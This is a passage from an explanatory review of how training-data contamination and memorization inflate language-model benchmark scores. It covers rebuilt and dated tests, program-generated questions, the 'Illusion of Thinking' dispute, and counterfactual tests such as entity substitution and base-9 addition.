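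They could rebuild only part of the test. The makers of TruthfulQA had filtered many of its questions by discarding those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. Haimes and colleagues therefore worked with questions about misconceptions that had not gone through the filter. They wrote new ones by hand and revised them until the set passed four checks:

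| Check | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of three models trained before TruthfulQA came out | 1.2 to 3.3 points apart | No difference |
| A classifier trained to tell old questions from new | Right 53.7% of the time | 50% |
| People looking for the one new question among three | Right 31.3% of the time | 33.3% |
| How similar in meaning the questions in each set are | No significant difference | No difference |

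The difficulty check is the most important and the least precise. For two of the three models, the margin of error was 7 to 8 points, so the new questions could be several points harder and still pass the check. Weak models' scores are also a poor measure of difficulty. Haimes and colleagues compare these models to an elementary-school pupil who takes two mathematics tests, one covering all the school years and one that jumps from eighth grade to university. The pupil will get similar scores on both. To reduce this problem, the researchers gave the old models worked examples and other help. Using old models to compare GSM8K and GSM1k has the same weakness.

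Twenty newer models then took both versions, and some scored as much as 16 points higher on the original. The inflation was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. The imprecise difficulty check alone is unlikely to explain gaps above 10 points, but it could partly explain smaller ones. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, GPT-3.5 filled in a missing answer option from TruthfulQA word for word in 10% of cases, GPT-4 in 12% and Mistral 7B in 15%. The model with the most inflation reproduced the least text, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

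GPT and Claude models had inflated scores on TruthfulQA but not on GSM8K, perhaps because the two benchmarks ask different kinds of questions. A strong model can solve school math problems without recalling the answers, but a question about a misconception usually depends on one particular fact, and knowing about brain plasticity doesn't help with a question about another misconception. A model that learned its facts from TruthfulQA does know them, but its score overstates how well it avoids false beliefs in general.

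### Scores before and after the cutoff

Rebuilding a test takes months, and the new version goes out of date as soon as it is published. But programming contests produce new problems every week. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 of them, dated from May 2023 to May 2024, from three contest websites, mainly LeetCode and AtCoder. It recorded the date of each problem, so a tester can score a model only on problems from a chosen period.

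Monthly scores on LeetCode problems dropped sharply. DeepSeek-Base-33B solved about 60% of those from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's scores fell starting with problems from November 2023, which OpenAI gives as the model's cutoff date. Codestral, a programming model from Mistral, solved 36.5% of the problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

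Each month has only about 18 LeetCode problems, so small changes in score from month to month mean little. But the models' scores dropped in different months, close to each model's own cutoff or release date. If LeetCode had become harder, all the scores would have dropped at the same time. GPT-4 Turbo, whose cutoff was before the first problem, showed no drastic change, and scores on AtCoder problems were fairly stable for nearly all models. Recall of LeetCode problems explains this pattern better than a change in difficulty.

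LiveBench is updated regularly and covers a broader set of subjects, including coding, data analysis and mathematics. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on mathematics competitions and usually tests models between a few hours and a few days after a competition ends, before a developer could realistically train on the problems. By late 2025 it had covered 162 problems from seven competitions.

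They also looked for contamination in older competitions by comparing models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They used human contestants' scores to account for any difference in difficulty. For example, if reaching the top 10% of contestants took a higher score in 2024, a model should also score higher on the 2024 problems. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous competition that is probably less common in training data.

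AIME has only 30 problems a year, so an excess of 10 points is three problems and could be chance for any one model. Finding that excess in many models is only slightly better evidence, because the 2024 problems may have been easier for models but not for people. An excess of 40 points is much harder to explain without exposure to the problems during training.

In the 2025 evaluation, the best models averaged about 91% on competitions with numerical answers. Balunovic and colleagues expected that such competitions would become too easy to separate the leading models, possibly as early as 2026. MathArena has continued to add problems, including 33 from the HMMT competition of February 2026. *USA* (2026), a September paper about training language agents, used those 33 problems as a fresh test. By then they had been public for seven months, so they were new only to models with a training cutoff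 before the competition.

### When scores stay the same

Some dated tests show no drop after the cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) drew on 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from these papers into multi-step questions, of which 1,643 remained after automatic filtering and a check by people. Eight models with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025 answered them.

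Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 points after the cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8), but it should have fallen if having read a paper helped a model answer the question based on it. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats eight models in two subjects as 16 independent results even though the models answered the same questions.

One interpretation is that the models recalled nothing. A theorem may appear only once or twice among trillions of training tokens, and the experiments on forgetting suggest that a model would retain little of it. The other interpretation, which Zhang, Dev and colleagues favor, is that the models retained something from the papers but didn't match it to the questions o4-mini had made from it.

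They tested this with questions that kept the original wording. They removed five important terms from each paper's abstract and had models fill in the blanks. On 400 of the papers, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on those published after their cutoffs. On papers from an earlier study, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on those published after their cutoffs. These drops fit the idea that models remember the wording of papers they have read. But the smaller drops could be chance, and new research also brings new terms, which would make later abstracts harder to complete even for a model that had memorized no abstracts.

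Rewording LiveCodeBench problems gives a clearer comparison, because the solution stays the same. The researchers had o4-mini reword 400 problems and tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had both done worse on problems published after their training cutoffs. Neither model showed a clear drop on the reworded problems. If a change in difficulty over time had caused the original drop, it should have remained after rewording, so the cause was probably recall that depended on the wording. In a similar test on news events, rewording the questions reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop only from 7.6 to 5.0 points, which makes sense because a model needs to know about the event however the question is worded.

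The researchers then analyzed OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if one training document counted slightly more. They took 40 papers from the training data and mixed them with other training documents to make a set of 10,000. The source paper was the most influential document for 77.5% of fill-in questions and 17.5% of questions written by a language model. The sample is small, and some of the difference is unsurprising because a fill-in question contains most of the abstract.

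These experiments make the second reading plausible, but rewriting may prevent recall rather than hide it. If a model can't connect a question to a paper it has read, the paper doesn't raise its score. A stable score is therefore poor evidence that a model never saw the source, as Zhang, Dev and colleagues stress, but better evidence that seeing it didn't help. Even the latter conclusion assumes that the questions stayed equally hard. The researchers suggest that later papers may have contained more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier and could cancel out a real drop in scores. Comparing models with different training cutoffs on questions from the same month would help to settle this.

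### Ways in which new questions fail

A recently published question can closely resemble an older one. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for earlier versions of competition problems and found similar ones for 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT 2025 problems. Most were among the easier problems, and the researchers judged that the overlap didn't affect the overall results. Training on semantic duplicates of some benchmark items can also inflate a model's score on truly new items from the same benchmark.

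A question can be new to a model and still be of a very familiar kind. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of one model that has seen 3 school mathematics problems and another that has seen 10,000. The first may still need to reason through its next problem, while the second may need only a habit, which the paper compares to muscle memory. GSM1k can't distinguish reasoning from this kind of habit, because its problems were written to resemble those in GSM8K.

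A model's training cutoff is often uncertain. When a company doesn't publish one, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. This is a cautious way to find problems the model has not seen, but it makes comparisons between old and new problems less accurate. If the real cutoff was six months before the release, six months of unseen problems count as old, which makes the gap in scores look smaller. A stated cutoff that is too early also shrinks the gap, because some problems the model has seen count as new. A company could also update a model after release without changing its name, which is why the MathArena researchers test so soon after each competition.

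A model that can search the web may also find the answer during the test, so Zhang, Dev and colleagues turned web search off. They also tested open models run by other firms, in case some companies' systems were still looking things up, and found similar trends.

### Whether private tests last longer

Benchmark makers can try to keep questions new by never publishing them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined whether this makes a benchmark useful for longer. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart and are near the highest level that any model has reached. With s₁ as the best score, s₅ as the fifth best and n as the number of questions, they calculate

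E = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / E)²)

E is a rough measure of the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. The usual formula divides by n, but the researchers use √n so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth best scores 88%, saturation is 0.77 on a test with 900 questions and 0.41 on one with 10,000. The researchers count 0.7 or higher as high saturation.

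One study of 60 benchmarks found high saturation in 29, and private benchmarks did no better than public ones. But only 4 of the 60 were private, so a single benchmark moves the private group's rate by 25 percentage points, and the study could easily have missed a real advantage. Age seemed to matter more. The share with high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, though this trend wasn't statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the saturation formula works.

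Saturation is also different from contamination. Models can reach top scores on a private test by getting better at the task, even if the questions stay secret. The study gives reason to doubt that private tests will stay difficult, but it doesn't show that they fail to prevent recall.

### Questions nobody had answered

A model cannot recall an answer that nobody knew when it was trained. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) came close to meeting this condition with 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. Experts had worked out the answers but, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had published them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right with web access and 46 without, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right in both conditions. Each model had only one attempt, so these differences could be due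 to chance.

Many of the problems adapt a published calculation. One is to calculate the Page time, a quantity from black hole theory, in four spacetime dimensions instead of the published five. The solver has to change the equations and then solve them numerically, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, which had web access, used formulas that hold only in five dimensions. Models made similar mistakes on the hard variants in MATH-Perturb, but on the Page time problem they could have copied the formulas from the paper during the test.

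Chandra and colleagues can't completely rule out a leak, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems. But on several problems, the answer key was wrong because the experts had made subtle errors, and GPT-6 Astra gave the right answer. A model reciting a leaked key would have repeated those errors.

The models probably recalled a lot of physics. Without web access, they solved problems that depend on formulas from papers they had not been given, and the researchers conclude that the models had memorized large parts of the literature. A model might derive some of these formulas itself, but one problem uses notation that a person couldn't understand without looking up the original paper. A model that solves such a problem seems to be both recalling a published method and adapting it.

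In mathematics, AI has answered questions that no person had been able to answer. Chandra and colleagues cite the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the "dying percolation conjecture", which is about random networks. AI agents solved both in 2026. The questions had been public for years, so they were almost certainly in the training data, but there was no solution to memorize. Both results come with formal proofs, which a computer can check without an answer key.

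These results show that some AI systems can produce answers they haven't seen, but not how those systems arrive at answers they have seen. A model that could solve an AIME problem may still recall its answer. A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. The results provide little evidence about weaker models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, solved only about half of the physics problems.

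How much recall inflates a test score depends on how many of the items the model could have solved without it. Success in physics or mathematics doesn't show how many items a model could work out on a test of medical diagnosis or common misconceptions.

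## Questions generated by a program

Testers can use a program to produce new questions and their answers in seconds, instead of having people write them. The templates behind GSM-Symbolic start from existing questions, while a generator needs only rules for building problems of a certain kind.

### From a random graph to a question

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, build each problem from a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. For arithmetic, the graph is a tree that starts from several given numbers and combines them step by step into one result. A small example takes four steps:

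1. Draw the structure. The program creates four starting values, a, b, c and d. It then makes e from a and b, f from c and d, and g from e and f.
2. Fill it in at random. Say a = 7, b = 2, c = 5 and d = 3, with multiplication for e, addition for f and subtraction for g.
3. Compute the answer. Here e = 14 and f = 8, so g = 6.
4. Write the text: "The value of a is 7. The value of b is 2," and so on, ending with "What is the value of g?"

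The program calculates the answer from the graph, so nobody has to solve the question to make the answer key. It can make questions harder by adding levels to the tree, shuffling the sentences or inserting irrelevant ones.

Suppose the tree has d levels and each calculation combines w values. With k possible operations and n possible starting numbers, the number of different questions is

N = k^((w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1)) × n^(w^(d−1))

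The example has three levels, so it contains three operations and four starting numbers. If each operation can be addition, subtraction or multiplication, and each starting number can be from 1 to 10, there are 3³ × 10⁴ = 270,000 possible questions. This is few enough that a developer who trained a model on a million random draws would cover about 98% of them. A fourth level raises the total to about 219 billion, and allowing six kinds of operation instead of three raises it further to about 28 trillion. The formula counts 7 × 2 and 2 × 7 as different questions, so the number of distinct problems is smaller.

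Zhu and colleagues generated seven kinds of problem in mathematics, logic and algorithms. GPT-4 did best, and most scores fell sharply as the underlying graphs grew. Four models scored zero on every task. The developers of two of them, phi-1.5 and WizardMath-13B, had reported excellent results on public benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues suggest contamination or poor training data as possible reasons. But some questions have only two possible answers, so guessing should get about half of them right. A score of zero more likely means these models didn't write their answers in the required format.

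Other researchers have since used random arithmetic to check whether contamination explained some surprising results with Qwen models.

### A test with 44 generators

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR conference in 2026) applies the same idea to 44 tasks. The 29 easy tasks are mostly basic arithmetic and statistics. The five medium tasks, in 49 variations, are about number sequences, and the ten hard ones, in 68 variations, include Sudoku and logic puzzles. For puzzles with several valid solutions, a solver finds all of them, and the scoring program accepts any. The generator shrinks a problem if the answer might not fit within the model's output limit.

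The researchers tested 101 models. The table gives the accuracy of five of them, in percent:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with tools | 97.3 | 81.7 | 71.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3 | 75.3 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4 | 77.3 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5 | 46.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.8 | 46.5 | 27.2 |

GPT-5 could use tools, for example to run code, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. Without tools, its overall accuracy fell by 16.8%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano's fell by 44.0%. Accuracy on some puzzles dropped abruptly as the puzzles got larger. Models solved 80 to 90% of Sudokus on a 4×4 grid but fewer than 10% on the usual 9×9 grid.

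Srivastava and colleagues conclude that older benchmarks overestimate reasoning, because models that scored over 90% on GSM8K got only about 50% on generated tasks. But the generated tasks include Sudoku, which isn't a variant of a GSM8K word problem. A model could solve a word problem it had never seen and still fail at Sudoku, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure recall.

The researchers claim protection only against recall of exact problems, and they count learning a general method from similar problems as real ability. That protection depends on how many different problems a generator can produce. BeyondBench's count includes the random seeds that start the program, although two seeds can produce the same problem. One of its tasks is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.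 The paper gives more than 10¹⁸ versions, with 3 to 12 disks, random starting positions and different letters for the pegs. But n disks have only 3ⁿ legal arrangements. If the goal is always the same, there are about 800,000 puzzles across all disk counts, or 12 billion if every choice of letters counts as a new puzzle.

### Making the test at the moment of use

Programming problems are harder to generate from scratch, because a useful one needs a realistic task. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DyCodeEval, which starts from an existing problem and uses language models to change the setting while keeping the logic. For example, a task about flattening nested lists could become one about listing everything in boxes that contain other boxes. The researchers tried the method on two problem sets with 18 models.

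When *DyCodeEval* rewrites a problem in this way, the underlying task stays the same, so the rewriting protects better against recall of a particular text than of a solution method.

Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) make the general case for this approach in *Static Benchmarks Are Broken*. They argue that a fixed test will always end up rewarding memorization when developers train on the whole web, so testers should generate a new test for each evaluation. As evidence, they cite lower scores on altered versions of MMLU and GSM8K questions, but scores can also drop without any contamination. Their argument doesn't depend on this evidence, because a test that did not exist during training cannot have leaked, provided the generator has enough possible questions. They call the remaining weaknesses of generated tests tractable, which is optimistic because a developer can also train on questions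 from the generator.

### Chess positions with and without precedents

A generator can also control how familiar its questions are. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, did this with three groups of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions come from openings and occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
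- Partly familiar positions result from ten random legal moves by each side and do not occur in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model had to name the best move. A chess program then measured how much the model's choice worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum. The table shows the average loss per move, so lower is better. Four of the six GPT-5 figures were calculated from percentages in the paper.

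| Model | Familiar | Partly familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Without extended reasoning, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did no better in unfamiliar positions than a program choosing legal moves at random, even when the researchers left out the models' many illegal moves. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 51.6% in unfamiliar ones, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. An output limit cut off 40% of Claude's replies on unfamiliar positions, which inflated its figure, but the share was still 54.3% among its other replies.

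Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence of a failure to generalize, because the rules are the same in every position. Differences in move quality are harder to interpret, since random positions may be more difficult. Difficulty could also lead to illegal moves. In one of the random positions, White is in check, which rules out most moves, and two of the models gave moves that left White in check. Checks are much rarer in standard openings. The study does not compare the models with human players.

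With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss in unfamiliar positions fell from 846 to 299, which is still about the value of a knight or bishop on every move. The researchers stress that the loss in unfamiliar positions was 16 times the loss in familiar ones with little reasoning and 25 times with moderate reasoning, which they interpret as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. But the difference between the two losses shrank from 795 to 287, and the ratio grew only because GPT-5 made hardly any mistakes in familiar positions. The improvement of 547 in positions without precedents is better evidence that reasoning helps with new problems.

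The study tested extended reasoning only in GPT-5, a model from August 2025. It ran Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 at their lowest reasoning settings, so it doesn't show how well those two models can play. Much stronger models have come out since.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) started a wide public argument about whether language models reason. Like GSM-Symbolic, the study came from Apple. It tested reasoning models on four generated puzzles that could be enlarged step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, or 31 moves with five disks and 255 with eight. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

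In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below the limit on output length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk tower but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. They conclude that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalize.

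*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out two flaws in the study. First, the longest answers exceeded the models' output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes some 328,000 tokens, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write only 64,000. Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the study had marked models as failing for not solving impossible puzzles.

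Both objections are correct, but they don't explain the collapse. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen argues that models may choose to stop early, and cites one that wrote it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues reply in a revised version of their paper that the models made wrong moves, typically around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. They removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and all towers above 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because most models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs.

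Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded. Asking for a program avoids the output limit, but success is poor evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models could have recalled.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving it ten attempts at each size. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so the output limit no longer mattered, but the model still struggled with about eight disks or more. In River Crossing, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which is easier than it sounds because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across. Four or five pairs with a boat for three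 were much harder, so a puzzle's size is a poor measure of its difficulty.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

A model can fail a long puzzle because it doesn't know how to solve it, or because it makes a slip somewhere along the way. Only the former is a failure to generalize. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and one wrong move ruins the solution, its chance of completing T moves is pᵀ. In the Tower of Hanoi, this gives:

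| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would appear to collapse between five and eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. River Crossing with three pairs takes only eleven moves, which the same model would complete 90% of the time, so small slips can't explain the failures there. Those failures are better evidence that the models had no working method, though Gemini 2.5 Pro later had little trouble with puzzles of that size.

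One of Apple's own experiments suggests that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because they made slips in carrying out the solution. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. If they had failed for lack of a method, supplying one should have helped. Shojaee and colleagues instead consider the result a further sign of limited reasoning.

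Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution separately by giving models everything else they needed. The prompt contained a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Without written reasoning, nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half the trials.

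The error rate also rose during the task, so pᵀ with a constant p is too simple. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later ones. Reasoning models did not have this problem. When tested on how many steps they could complete in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers numbered the disks in random order so that a memorized list of moves would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed on long answers, in a pattern consistent with small random errors adding up.

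Some evidence counts against this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10 disks. If every move carried the same risk of error, the number of disks shouldn't matter. The Apple researchers also switched off the random sampling of words in DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy still collapsed. That rules out unlucky sampling, but not other kinds of slip.

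Language models can complete long procedures when something limits their errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built on language models that made no mistakes in solving a 20-disk tower, which takes over a million moves. *LEAD* (2026) finds that long tasks become reliable through isolating each step, rather than merely shortening the text a model has to read. Neither result shows that a single model can do the same unaided. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles and models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, still describes failures that begin as puzzles grow.

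The post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticizes the Apple study for neglecting simple explanations in favor of a more interesting one. This criticism is fair for the Tower of Hanoi. A model that loses track after 40 moves is unreliable, but the mistake isn't evidence that it memorized the first 40.

### What generated questions leave out

If a model has trained on questions from a generator, new questions from that generator test a skill it has already practised. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-13B-chat on DyVal's questions, the model improved on harder questions from the same generator and on six existing benchmarks, including GSM8K. BeyondBench's generator is a free software package, so any developer can use it to produce unlimited practice material, though the resulting gains may be shallow. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping some generators private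 or by including types of puzzle that no earlier test has used.

A wrong rule in a generator can also spoil a whole category of questions rather than a single one, as it did in River Crossing. BeyondBench may have such a fault. Nearly every model, from one with 0.6 billion weights to GPT-5, followed the required answer format on exactly 92.00% of the medium tasks. Models that differ so much in ability are unlikely to fail equally often, so the cause is probably a prompt or scoring rule that affects 8% of the questions.

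The method works best for problems with a clear structure and an answer that a program can calculate, such as those in arithmetic, logic and games. No program can compute the right treatment for a patient or decide whether a legal argument is convincing. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover a narrow range of reasoning. They also barred the models from running code, comparing this to a mathematics exam in which students may not use software. The rule makes sense for studying how a model reasons step by step, but someone who needed to solve a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle would use a program.

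Overall scores also depend on the mix of questions in the test. On BeyondBench, a version of Qwen2.5-72B specialized in mathematics scored 48.5% overall, below the general version's 53.4%. It did better on number sequences (55.4% against 46.2%) but much worse on the hard puzzles (12.6% against 33.4%). A test with a large enough share of number sequences would have ranked it above the general version.

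## Answers that depend on information given in the conversation

A generator can produce questions that no model has seen, but the rules behind them, such as those of arithmetic or Sudoku, are usually familiar. Testers can change the rules too, by putting the facts or rules a model needs into the context. They choose material that makes parametric knowledge, meaning what the model knows from training, either useless, as with the laws of an invented country, or misleading, as when the context changes something the model already knows.

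Addition in base 9 is an example of the misleading kind. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries when its total reaches nine instead of ten. To add 57 and 46, a solver first adds 7 and 6. That makes thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so the solver writes 4 and carries 1. Then 5 + 4 + 1 makes ten, which is one nine and one left over, so the answer is 114. A model that answers 103 has used base 10 despite the instruction. Sums such as 23 + 41 can't be used to detect this error, because the answer is 64 in both bases.

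Such a test needs two controls. The first is to run it without the context. If a model still gets the answers right, they did not depend on the context. The second is to check that the model has understood the new rule. For base 9, the tester can ask which number comes after 18. The answer is 20. If a model answers 19, it has not understood the rule, so its wrong sums are little evidence of how well it can add.

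### Changed names in a passage

Researchers used this design before chatbots were common. In many question-answering systems, one program found a relevant passage and a language model then read it and answered. To test whether the model relied on the passage or on its memory, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer with another name wherever it appeared in the passage, a method called entity substitution. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered Germany after reading an altered passage in which the US declared war on Taiwan.

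The researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. They calculated

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 altered questions, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%.

Their main model was a version of Google's T5, fine-tuned on a large set of questions and passages. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning data but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not appear in that data. If the altered passages had simply been hard to read, the model should have returned to the original answer about as often in both groups, so the difference suggests that it was recalling answers. Larger models relied on memory more. The ratio on familiar questions rose from below 15% with 60 million weights to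 at least 50% with 11 billion.

A model that answers from memory may still be able to use the passage it is given. Longpre and colleagues found higher memorization ratios in models trained with passages that were less relevant, presumably because they had learned that passages often don't help. Adding altered passages to the fine-tuning data cut the ratio on familiar questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. It also raised accuracy on unaltered questions by 7.1 points when both the questions and their answers were new. The original failures therefore came largely from a tendency to rely on memory, which further training could change.

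Relying on memory can also be sensible. When the researchers replaced a number or date with the name of a person, place or organization, the model gave the original answer rather than the replacement at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. A model that ignores obvious nonsense is harder to fool with false documents. A tester who wants to measure something other than this resistance should tell the model to treat the passage as true.

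The substitutions also made some passages harder to answer from. When the researchers themselves answered questions using a sample of passages, they picked the intended answer 82% of the time after a substitution, compared with 91% for the originals.

According to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), entity substitution became the most popular test of how systems handle conflicting knowledge. The paper also separates facts a model had already learned from facts it had not, because an altered passage may not create a conflict if the model never learned the original fact. Testing the model without the passage can show which facts it had learned.

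The original answer is a sign of recall only if it no longer appears anywhere in the context. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) describes a test with several passages per question. When a quarter of the passages were altered, the model gave the original answer 67% of the time and the substitute 10%, but it could have read the original answer in one of the unaltered passages. When all of the passages were altered, it never gave the original answer and gave the substitute 68% of the time.

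### Familiar tasks under new rules

While entity substitution changes a fact, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of whole tasks, for example by asking for addition in bases other than 10. They tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, each in its usual form and under unusual conditions. They argued that a model with a general method should do about equally well in both. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, on two-digit addition when prompted to think step by step.

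| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next number (the check) | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Addition, no examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Addition, 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 usually passed the check in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong, so a misunderstood instruction can't explain most of the errors. Difficulty doesn't explain the results well either. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, and there is no obvious reason why adding in base 8 should be easier than in base 9. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both are more common in training data.

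GPT-4 had probably stored a method more than a list of answers. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough to memorize, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. GPT-4 still got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, compared with 14.6% in base 9, and it can hardly have memorized tens of millions of sums. A well-practiced method that works only in base 10 would also explain why accuracy declines more slowly in base 10 as the numbers get longer, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of memorization.

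GPT-4 got 88.4% of the base-9 additions right when the prompt included 16 worked examples, which suggests that it can add in base 9, at least when it has examples to follow. It may have learned the method from the examples, or they may have led it to use a method it already had.

Other tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when the prompt described an imaginary language that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In chess, it was 87.8% accurate at judging whether four-move openings were legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting places, accuracy fell to 53.6%, little better than guessing, although GPT-4 always identified the new starting places correctly.

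A new rule can make a task longer as well as less familiar. One task asks for a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A model that knows each melody only in its usual key has to recall the note and then shift it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a model look worse than it is. Their results can also make a model look better than it is, because nobody knows how often the "unusual" conditions appear in training data. They conclude that reasoning and reciting are two ends of a range, and note that models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the new ones. They did not test people, who might also make more mistakes in base 9.

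### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problem, without any practice. Some of the problems use strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

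In their *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that GPT-3 might be reciting training data. They repeated the letter problems with an invented alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r. If x y l k changes to x y l w, then z t n j should change to z t n r, because r follows j in this alphabet. A model that relies on the ordinary alphabet would answer z t n k.

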